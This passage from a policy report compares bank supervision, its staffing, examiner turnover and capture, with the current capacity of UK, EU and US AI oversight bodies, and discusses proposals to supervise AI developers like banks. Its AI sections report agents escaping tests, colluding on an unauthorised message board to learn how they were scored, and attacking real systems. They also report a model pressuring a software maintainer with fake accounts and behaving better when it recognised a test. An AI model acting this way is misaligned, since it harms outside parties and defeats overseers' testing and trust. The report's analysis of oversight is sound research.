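Kandrac and Schlusche point out that their result seems to conflict with the finding that the number of examiners made no difference. The two may be compatible, because states with troubled banks probably hire more examiners, which would hide any benefit from having them. The Dallas move also reduced the examiners' experience as well as their number. The people who left knew the institutions, and the proportion of trainees among the district's examiners in 1984 was about twice the national figure. Hours and skill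 fell sharply together, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from either. The 1986 campaign reversed both declines at once by bringing in many staff from other districts.

Hirtle and colleagues measured hours but could not observe the quality of the work. A Reserve Bank may well assign its best examiners to its most important banks, in which case some of the apparent effect of extra hours comes from better examiners. The state ratings are the only evidence here that separates skill from hours, and they suggest that skill matters more. But the 50 states differ in many other ways, and the ratings measure how strict examiners were, which is only a rough guide to how much those examiners understood.

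A government setting a supervisory budget can therefore be fairly confident that large cuts do harm and that more attention helps, but not that hiring another examiner is worth more than further training for the existing ones. Each of the three studies has at least one author who worked for the Fed, which has an interest in the answer because it is a supervisor itself, but outsiders could not have obtained the records of examiners' hours.

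### Who stays at a regulator

Whether agencies can keep skilled people depends partly on pay. A good measure of the pay gap should compare what the same person could earn at the agency and in industry. Shive and Forster found that financial firms hire former regulators at a salary premium, but their figures are for top executives and do not show what an ordinary examiner would gain by leaving.

Job moves provide less direct evidence. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 35,000 CVs of current and former employees of American bank regulators from a professional networking site. Outside recessions, about 3% to 3.5% of the sample moved from a regulator to the private sector in a typical year. More left when the economy was growing and when local banks were profitable. Before the 2007–09 crisis, these departures explained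 most of the change in regulators' staffing over the business cycle, as Bond and Glode's model would predict.

Better-educated staff left sooner. Of the people who joined a regulator in 1988, 12% left within three years, compared with 36% of those who joined two decades later. Some of this increase may be because people who spent only a year at a regulator in 1988 had dropped the job from their CVs by 2013. The sample also covers all staff at these agencies, including the Fed's many employees who never examined a bank. Even so, it is some of the most detailed evidence available that regulators have trouble keeping the people who would be hardest to replace.

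People moved between regulators and the private sector less than half as often as people in the private sector changed employers. The agencies had difficulty because of which staff left and when, rather than because turnover was unusually high.

### What banks want from former regulators

PBS reported that by 2014 Sheila Bair, who had led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the financial crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated. Such a ban makes sense if the hope of a bank job makes examiners lenient, but not if that hope makes them better at their work.

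The two accounts make different predictions about when regulators leave for the private sector. If banks reward leniency, fewer should leave from places where enforcement is severe. Lucca and colleagues instead found more departures in the states and years with more of the harshest measures, such as orders to stop unsafe practices and the withdrawal of deposit insurance. Agarwal and colleagues' finding about state examiners fits this pattern, because examiners in the lenient states seldom moved to finance.

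Neither result rules out leniency by individual examiners. A bank may need former regulators most when it is in trouble with current ones, and it can hire a lenient examiner during a strict period. Lucca and colleagues also raise the concern that regulators may favour complicated rules because knowing them will be worth money later.

Shive and Forster studied the hiring of former regulators as executives at US financial firms from 2001 to 2015. When a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors would welcome either expertise or favours, so the rise alone does not show which they expected. The firms' later behaviour is more informative. In the following quarter, the firm-specific volatility of their share prices fell by about 7.5% of its average level. They also borrowed less relative to their capital, partly by paying smaller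 dividends. None of this happened when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it.

This pattern suggests that firms often hired former regulators to fix a problem, perhaps because their supervisor had told them to. If so, the new executive's skill may deserve only part of the credit for reducing risk, since a firm under such pressure would have had to do so anyway. Shive and Forster found little sign that agencies went easier on these firms in the two years before or after the appointment. But they could see only public enforcement actions, and bank supervisors do most of their work in private. They concluded that any trading of jobs for favours was not flagrant.

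Other research fits the capture explanation better. Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 largest diversified US banks and found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", roughly the influence and inside knowledge built up in office. They argue that this gives the biggest banks an unfair advantage. Banks may be paying for both skill and influence, since a former official's knowledge of how an agency makes decisions can help a bank comply with the rules or get around them.

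On balance, the evidence suggests that the hope of a bank job does not generally make examiners lenient. It is weak evidence about senior officials, who are few and have more favours to give.

### Dedicated teams and the risk of capture

The Fed assigns a dedicated team to each of the largest banks. In 2014 each team reportedly had 15 to 20 people, several times as many as the team that supervised RBS in 2007. However, the Fed shares the work with other agencies such as the OCC, whose team at JPMorgan was even larger. Team members can learn how one bank makes its money and which of its managers to believe. They also spend years dealing with the same bankers, and Kwak thinks this is how officials come to share an industry's assumptions.

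Supervisory agencies try to limit this by rotating senior examiners to other banks after some years, but rotation loses knowledge that took years to acquire. The 1986 campaign suggests that newcomers can still be effective, since the visiting staff had no personal knowledge of the institutions they inspected. However, Kandrac and Schlusche thought such knowledge might have helped them achieve more, and a savings institution with property loans is much easier to understand than a global bank. Rotation also helps only if the next examiner is equally strict. When banks that had been supervised by both federal and state agencies every year moved to having them in turn, their ratings improved relative to those of similar banks outside the scheme, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to weaker supervision.

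Cooling-off periods address the influence of job offers rather than familiarity. A US law passed in 2004 bars a bank's senior examiner from taking a paid position there for a year after leaving the agency. It does not cover junior staff or stop the examiner from joining a rival bank. A lifetime ban like Bair's would remove more of the temptation, but according to Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, Lucca and colleagues warn that restricting moves may make it even harder for agencies to attract and keep talented people. Since better-educated staff already leave early, a short ban on examiners working for a bank they have just examined looks like a reasonable compromise.

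### The cuts at the Federal Reserve

On 30 October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told staff that she would cut its supervision and regulation division from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). The Fed already planned to cut its whole workforce by 10%, so supervision would lose about three times that share. Banking Dive, which saw Bowman's memo, said she hoped to achieve most of the reduction through retirements, ordinary departures and voluntary buyouts.

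The Fed presented its changes to supervision as a way to build "a more effective supervisory framework" that would promote banks' safety, according to American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*. If examiners stop pursuing minor procedural faults, as the Fed's new policy intends, a smaller staff may be enough to do the important work.

Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, replied that the cuts would make supervisors less able to look ahead and to act quickly and forcefully. He said the Fed had needed nearly a decade to build its supervisory capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). Former regulators interviewed for Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts* warned that the cuts might make the division less efficient, the opposite of what Bowman intended.

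The Dallas move is the obvious precedent for Barr's side, but Dallas lost more than three-quarters of its supervision staff almost at once, whereas the Fed planned to lose 30% over 14 months. The Fed's cuts also fall on the Washington division that directs supervision, not on the examiners at the regional Reserve Banks who deal with most banks day to day. If the cuts do harm, they are more likely to slow decisions and weaken analysis than to leave banks unexamined.

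The state ratings also give Bowman some support, because training and experience mattered in them and the number of examiners did not. But that argument works only if the Fed keeps its best people, which is difficult when departures are voluntary. The employees most willing to take a payment to leave are often those who can easily find another job, and Lucca and colleagues' evidence suggests that these would include many of the better educated. A 30% cut in posts could therefore remove more than 30% of the division's expertise, unless managers persuaded particular people to stay.

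Bowman had finished reorganising the division by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). The changes reached supervisors outside Washington in October, when Berry reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026) that the Fed was regrouping bank supervision into five regions, each with one person in charge. The Fed also planned to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Silicon Valley Bank failed under the lighter rules for banks of its size, and a higher threshold would put more banks under such rules while the Fed has fewer people in Washington to supervise them.

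## What AI oversight bodies can and cannot do so far

Three public bodies lead the official examination of frontier AI developers, and in late 2026 each has a different weakness. The UK AI Security Institute has a large technical staff but does not regulate anyone. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained strong legal powers on 2 August 2026 but has few staff to use them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a small budget and tests American companies' unreleased models only if the companies agree. By November 2026 the US government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

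### Staff, money and pay

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, compares the British and European bodies. More recent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's website, a Commission reply to a European Parliament member reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and budget slides presented in June 2026 by NIST, the standards agency that houses the US centre.

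| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 (August 2025) | No figure in its online profile (November 2026) | More than 140 (2026) |
| Technical staff | About 90 (August 2025), more than 100 (mid-2026) | No figure in its online profile | Most of the 40 or so people in its safety unit (2026) |
| Money | £100 million at its start in 2023 | $11.0 million, with $28.0 million planned for the 2027 fiscal year (June 2026) | €46.5 million (autumn 2025) |
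| Pay | Above normal civil service rates (autumn 2025) | No figure in its online profile | $55,000 to $120,000 in recent job adverts (autumn 2025) |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can request access for an evaluation (since August 2026) |
| Power to compel a developer | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand documents, order changes and impose fines (since August 2026) |

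The sums are only roughly comparable. Britain's £100 million was the institute's starting fund, not a yearly budget, and the EU office also has units that promote AI in robotics and health, according to the European Commission. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the US centre's operating budget at $15 million, not $11 million, and considers it too small. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to give the centre a legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even the planned increase would provide less than a third of that.

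The EU office's total also overstates how many people check the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates them, slightly fewer than the Commission's figure of more than 40. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, from August 2026, gives a combined 71 for that unit and the compliance unit, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027, which would bring the total to about 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 people in the two units, and that a report by the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

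The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification work had 45 staff for one company, and investigators thought that was too few. The EU's safety unit is no larger and has many companies to cover. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that the AI Office had sent requests for information to more than 30 developers of general-purpose models.

Pay makes it hard to hire more people. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures a year, according to Transformer. In Bond and Glode's terms, someone who could earn $1 million at a developer would have to value public service at $880,000 a year to take the best-paid of the advertised EU jobs. The low tax on EU salaries narrows the gap a little. Some people accept a large pay cut. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. The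 EU's safety unit hired Simon Möller from Google.

Salaries do not fully explain why Britain recruited faster, since both bodies compete with the same companies. The EU office can employ only EU citizens, faces pressure to balance nationalities and takes months to make an offer, by which time some candidates have accepted other jobs. It was still looking for a lead scientific adviser at least nine months after applications closed in December 2024, and has since appointed the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate. The UK institute hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and the government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people left the EU office for the UK institute in 2025. Changing hiring rules costs governments much less than matching developers' pay, so the part of the expertise gap caused by those rules is probably the easiest to close.

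Money also affects how much a test can reveal. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that estimates of a model's hacking ability depend on how much computing power testers use, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agency with skilled staff but a small computing budget could run a sound test and still conclude that a dangerous model was safe. Bank supervisors seldom have this problem, because checking a bank's loans depends more on staff than on equipment.

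### What the US government can demand

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that called for a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models. Developers would give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. In May, Trump had cancelled the signing of a draft hours before the ceremony over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

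The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress. Another article in the journal credited the order with starting work on a government benchmark that could measure when a model's hacking abilities had become dangerous. The order was therefore meant to give officials more information and a better understanding of one kind of risk, but it gave them no new authority over a developer that refused to take part.

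Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different authority and applied export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), Anthropic had to withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July.

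The department includes NIST, which houses the government's AI testing centre, but the centre's tests do not seem to have prompted the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, and criticised the government for acting without formal testing or an agreed threshold. Unlike the supervisors of RBS and Silicon Valley Bank, the officials acted within days, but the public could not examine their evidence.

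Fast action is valuable if the danger is real, and the government may have had good reasons it kept secret. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, accepted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the government was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Without a published test result, nobody outside the government can tell how much safety, rather than that dispute, motivated the withdrawal.

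Other developers soon had reason to cooperate. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limit, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress called this licensing in all but name. So did *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation paper from a different part of the political spectrum.

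The arrangement could also make developers less open, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. A developer that reports a worrying test result to the government now risks losing its product for weeks, and no published standard specifies which results would lead to that. Aviation law deals with this problem by requiring disclosure and setting out in advance what a design must achieve.

The framework was reportedly complete by early August, but the administration did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework does exclude open models, which anyone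 can download. This exempts the leading Chinese models, whose developers would have had little reason to volunteer.

The testing centre has a limited role. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's online profile, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An agency that both tests companies' products and defends the companies abroad could find it awkward to publish bad news about them.

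In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The centre's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that month, but this does not show how well the centre examines unreleased American models. If the reports are right, the centre may be doing good work that outsiders cannot judge.

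### Auditors hired by the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. They agreed on deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. They must also announce by then how they will introduce controls to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by that date.

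*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the labs' promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract.

Boeing's ODA unit is a useful comparison because Boeing also pays the people who check its work, and its managers put pressure on them even though the FAA can withdraw their authority. The White House's published deadlines give the government no role in choosing or dismissing an auditor and do not require anyone to publish the results. An outside firm with other clients may be more independent than a Boeing employee, but it will also want to keep a very large customer. How much the audits achieve will depend on terms the companies had not announced when they agreed to the dates, such as which records an auditor may see and whom it must tell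 about a problem.

### Europe's powers and their limits

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to do the following, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business publication Yicai, sets out:

- demand technical documents and other information (Article 91)
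- evaluate a model, and obtain access to it where necessary (Article 92)
- order the developer to correct a problem, or withdraw the model from the market (Article 93)
- impose fines (Article 101), which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, this is closer to a bank supervisor's authority than anything the British or American testing bodies have. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel through which people who work with AI developers can report wrongdoing. That could matter as much as the power to demand documents, since an official has to know a document exists before asking for it. A whistleblower, for example, gave the House committee Boeing's survey on undue pressure.

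Events just before these powers took effect provided their first test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests.

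The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, more than two months after gaining the power to do so. Euronews broke the news of the inquiry in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. So far, its inquiry has relied on what the companies chose to disclose and their answers to its questions.

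AI companies released several new models in the two months it took to draft questions. Bank supervision can be slower still, as an enforcement agreement with Silicon Valley Bank was unfinished after seven months. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics within the EU have complained about both the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. The two units have 71 people in total, so it is hard to tell whether the pace reflects reluctance or a lack of staff.

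The Commission's authority over these incidents is also in doubt, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers dispute that the act reaches so far. If they are right, the EU can regulate a model that Europeans use but not the tests in which it first becomes dangerous. Aircraft regulators don't have this gap, because they certify aircraft before use.

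### Who found out about the incidents

In most of the security-test incidents of 2026, outsiders learned from the frontier developer that something had gone wrong. These incidents are the best evidence so far on how outsiders find out about such problems.

The fullest outside account of the Hugging Face attack comes from METR, a private non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, whereas early press reports, drawing on OpenAI's disclosure, had described an attempt to cheat by stealing the answers.

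The difference matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that try to find out how their work will be graded. METR's findings therefore show that skilled outsiders with good access can add to a developer's own explanation. But METR is not a public body and cannot compel a company to open its records, so a developer with more to hide could refuse an investigation like this one.

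The agents' message board also suggests that OpenAI did not fully know what its systems were doing. If its staff believed the agents were isolated, a rule requiring the company to report what it knew would not have revealed the problem in time. A regulator would have had to examine the system directly, as with HBOS's loans.

The public record of Anthropic's incidents comes mainly from Anthropic. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the company published in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. The account is frank, and Boeing published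 nothing like it about MCAS before the crashes, but it is still the developer's own account. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

Four companies disclosed incidents within about two months, which suggests that developers were willing to be open once one of them had been. These disclosures cannot show how many incidents went unreported, because a company that did not look through its old test records would have had nothing to disclose.

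Britain provides the clearest case of a public body finding something important for itself. When the UK institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, no model in its tests had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to the journalist Elizabeth Greenberg. Seven months later, in one of the institute's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said that no harm had resulted.

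The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this, including whether it had thought the target was imaginary. Telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may come from recognising a test, and so might not carry over to ordinary use. Begley and colleagues found something similar at banks, whose risk reports looked most accurate when another exception would have brought a penalty.

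This was new information about how the model behaved. Anthropic had found no concealment in its own four incidents, but its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) describes the model's conduct in the British test as "a severe form of dishonesty". The published accounts do not rule out that Anthropic had already seen such behaviour in private, but they show that a public body had enough expertise to produce a serious finding, test rival explanations for it and get the developer to respond in public.

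The episode also counts against the institute, which put a member of the public at risk in a government test by leaving the model connected to the internet with its security safeguards switched off. Officials can cause a real attack by testing an AI agent, whereas testing a bank's risk model cannot make a loan default. Because the safeguards were off, the result is also better evidence of what the model is inclined to do than of what a normal customer would have experienced.

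The institute could not make Anthropic change anything. It could only publish its findings, which it did three months after the event. In this case it had enough information and understanding, and was evidently willing to report an embarrassing result, but it depended on the developer or another authority to act.

### Countries that rely on other people's tests

The Center for American Progress names only American and Chinese companies as developers of frontier models. If that list is complete, Britain and the EU, like smaller countries with far fewer experts, are examining other countries' products.

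Any country with enough skill and computing power can download and test open models, as the US centre did with GLM-5.2. Closed models, which include the most capable American ones, run on the developer's computers, so a foreign agency can test them before release only if the developer agrees. After release, it can use the same service as any customer, but it cannot examine the model's inner workings or remove its safeguards. It can also lose that access. A decision in Washington removed public access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, and an agency that relied on that access could not have tested the model during that time.

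The UK AI Security Institute shows what a country can achieve with good staff and cooperative companies, but few countries could copy it. Its job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (August 2026) describes the institute as the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world. The institute's warning about cheap tests applies most to smaller agencies, which are more likely to underestimate a model because they cannot pay for enough computing power.

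The alternative is to use other governments' test results, as aviation regulators do when they validate a foreign certificate. AI has no established equivalent. The American framework is unpublished, and Conner could not tell whether it allows developers to share models with other governments. If it does not, those governments may have no access to the largest source of early test results.

Governments do sometimes share what they learn. While testing unreleased models late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the US government first. American officials then briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Britain could check the claim because it already employed people who understood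 cryptography. A country without such experts would have had to trust the American assessment, and a country that the Americans did not brief would have had no assessment to evaluate.

In the EU, the AI Office oversees the most advanced models for all 27 member states, so each country does not need its own frontier testing team. National authorities still have to oversee many of the products that companies build with those models. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. National authorities will often have to rely on the AI Office or the developer to understand the underlying model.

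Losing researchers abroad makes it harder to staff oversight bodies. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that very few AI experts have European nationality, and that those in demand often move to the United States for higher pay or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, so it cannot replace them with Americans or Indians as the UK institute can. The evidence for this effect is expert opinion and a few known moves, not counts of who left and what they would have done at home. It fits Lucca and colleagues' finding that better-educated staff at American bank regulators left sooner. However, an examiner who leaves the Fed for a New York bank remains within reach of American supervisors, while a Finnish researcher who joins a San Francisco laboratory may take that knowledge out of reach of any authority in Finland.

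In autumn 2026 Finland and Norway led 20 other countries in calling for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supported the call, while the Trump administration opposed international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. A joint body could pay for tests that no small country could afford alone, but it would still need access to models that American companies control.

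## Studies and proposals that apply these precedents to AI

No AI oversight body has existed long enough to show which design works best, so people proposing new ones have borrowed from older industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, to work out which checks on AI a government should carry out itself and how many people it would need. The regimes include aircraft certification, medical devices, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, credit ratings and company accounts, but not bank supervision.

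### Who does the checking in nine industries

Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on features such as the severity and uncertainty of its risks, the difficulty of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. They had no direct measure of most of these, so they used proxies. They estimated uncertainty from the length of international technical standards and the share still in draft, and severity from the British government's register of national risks. They then ranked the industries by how much a public body does in developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it.

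Public bodies do more of the checking where the risks are severe and claims are costly to verify. Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average score (2.66) and the most public involvement, followed by aviation (2.43). Radio devices and company accounts had the lowest scores (1.43), and private firms do most of the checking in those fields. For AI, Stein and colleagues concluded that governments should take part directly in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or that involve secrets such as weapons knowledge. Private firms under public oversight could check a developer's management and security.

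The conclusion depends on how risky AI is, which the method cannot determine. Stein and colleagues gave AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86, from just above credit ratings to above nuclear cybersecurity. They also acknowledge that they described what regulators do without measuring whether it works. In their ranking, credit ratings had little public involvement, but the rating agencies' mistakes before the 2007–09 crisis are evidence against leaving the agencies alone.

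Their account of aviation is also too simple. They describe public bodies as heavily involved at all three stages, but the FAA typically delegates 90% or more of the compliance findings on a large airliner. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ranking reflects the FAA's formal authority but not the manufacturer's real authority. Because there are only nine cases, moving aviation from second place to the middle of the ranking would noticeably weaken the pattern.

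### Estimating the staff an AI regulator needs

Stein and colleagues estimated that about 1,800 FAA staff do work comparable to auditing, or 29 people per billion dollars of US commercial aircraft revenue, which is roughly $63 billion. At that rate, the American AI industry, whose 2024 revenue they put at $25 billion, would need about 720 people. They gave a range of 600 to 900.

The industry has grown a great deal since then. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $100 billion by July 2026. Applied to that figure, the same calculation gives 2,400 to 3,600 people, compared with 71 in the EU AI Office's two main units for general-purpose models.

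The result depends heavily on which industry one starts from:

| Field | Estimated auditing staff | Scaled to $25 billion of AI revenue | Scaled to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 2,400–3,600 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 1,000–1,600 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 400–800 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 | Under 120 |

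The estimate based on 40 nuclear specialists is larger than the one based on 1,800 aviation staff because the market for cybersecurity at nuclear plants is tiny. Market size reflects sales rather than the difficulty of the work, and having four times as many paying customers does not make a model take four times as long to test. Stein and colleagues accept that the size of the industry may not track the demand for audits, and call their estimate a rough first attempt.

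The figure of 1,800 is also uncertain. About three-quarters of it comes from the FAA's Flight Standards service, which mostly oversees airlines, pilots and mechanics. To separate auditing from other work, Stein and colleagues assumed that staff divided their time equally among the tasks in the agency's budget documents. Counting only the certification staff would reduce the estimate for a $100 billion industry from about 2,900 to about 720. On the other hand, the FAA can operate with this many staff because manufacturers' employees do most of the work, and Boeing's ODA unit alone had about 1,000 engineers. A regulator that tested AI models itself would not have that help.

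A less quoted estimate in the study is a better starting point because it depends on the number of models and the depth of the tests. Stein and colleagues asked people who work on AI audits how many staff a thorough examination of one model would take, and eleven replied. If the risks proved high, they expected each of four kinds of test to occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. The tests cover experts' attempts to misuse the model, its own dangerous tendencies, its effects on users and its effects on society. Managing the work and judging the evidence would bring the total to between 45 and 425 person-months per model. A regulator examining 20 new models or major updates a year would therefore need roughly 75 to 700 people. The range is very wide and the sample is small.

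### Supervising developers like banks

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should oversee AI companies much as they oversee banks. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Developers would report regularly on their models, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, read internal documents and sit in on meetings. At first they might do little more than pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, demand changes or revoke a licence.

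Supervision is attractive because officials need not know in advance what will go wrong. A fixed rule about AI may be out of date within a year, but supervisors can change the questions they ask. They would also learn about capabilities that a company had not announced and see how it was using its own models. Wills thinks this would build expertise in government before the most serious risks arrive.

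Two Wharton School professors, Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), made a similar case in The Wall Street Journal in May. Conti-Brown is a historian of bank supervision whose work distinguishes it from regulation. In passages quoted by *Experts Everywhere*, a blog post that attacks the idea, they argue that banks are too complex for legislation alone and "too dynamic for one-time approval", and that banks tell supervisors things they could never safely publish. Industry fees could fund their proposed AI supervisor. The president could remove its leaders, but its expert staff would have some protection from day-to-day politics.

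Close supervision takes many staff per company, but the total is manageable when there are few companies. In 2014, the Fed reportedly used teams of up to 20 people for each of its largest banks. Teams of 20 for six frontier AI developers would total 120 people, about as many as the EU AI Office expects to have in its two main units after its planned hiring in 2027. The teams would still need specialists to run large tests, but they would know each company well.

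*Experts Everywhere* objects that supervisors missed basic errors at the American banks that failed in 2023, and that a government hacked so often should not hold AI companies' secrets. The first point is partly right, because supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank had the facts and missed the main risk. But the Dallas move shows that having almost no supervisors is worse. Theft is a serious danger, and Wills concedes that supervisors would become a target. Supervisors could reduce this risk by testing models at the developer's offices, so that no copy left the building.

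Capture is harder to deal with. Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential, especially when companies pay far more than the government does, and says the remedy is careful design and good recruitment. Research on American bank examiners is mildly encouraging because it found little sign that the hope of a bank job makes them lenient, but none of those studies covered a pay gap as wide as the one in AI. Reviews that put the same question to every developer at once would help, because a supervisory team that had grown too trusting would stand out. Combining data from German banks likewise exposed underestimates of risk that were hard to see in any one bank's records.

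Conti-Brown has since suggested adding stress tests, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026). In a bank stress test, supervisors calculate whether the bank could survive a hypothetical recession. A test for an AI developer might simulate the theft of its model or an escape by its agents. Stress tests are reliable only if their assumptions are sound, though. Less than two months before Iceland's banks collapsed, the country's supervisor announced that they had passed their stress tests.

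American bank supervision is becoming less forceful while others propose to copy it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator is concerned that examiners will be unable to keep up with the risks AI creates for banks. Anyone who copies bank supervision therefore has to specify which version, since it has also included the light supervision of RBS.

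### An industry-funded regulator

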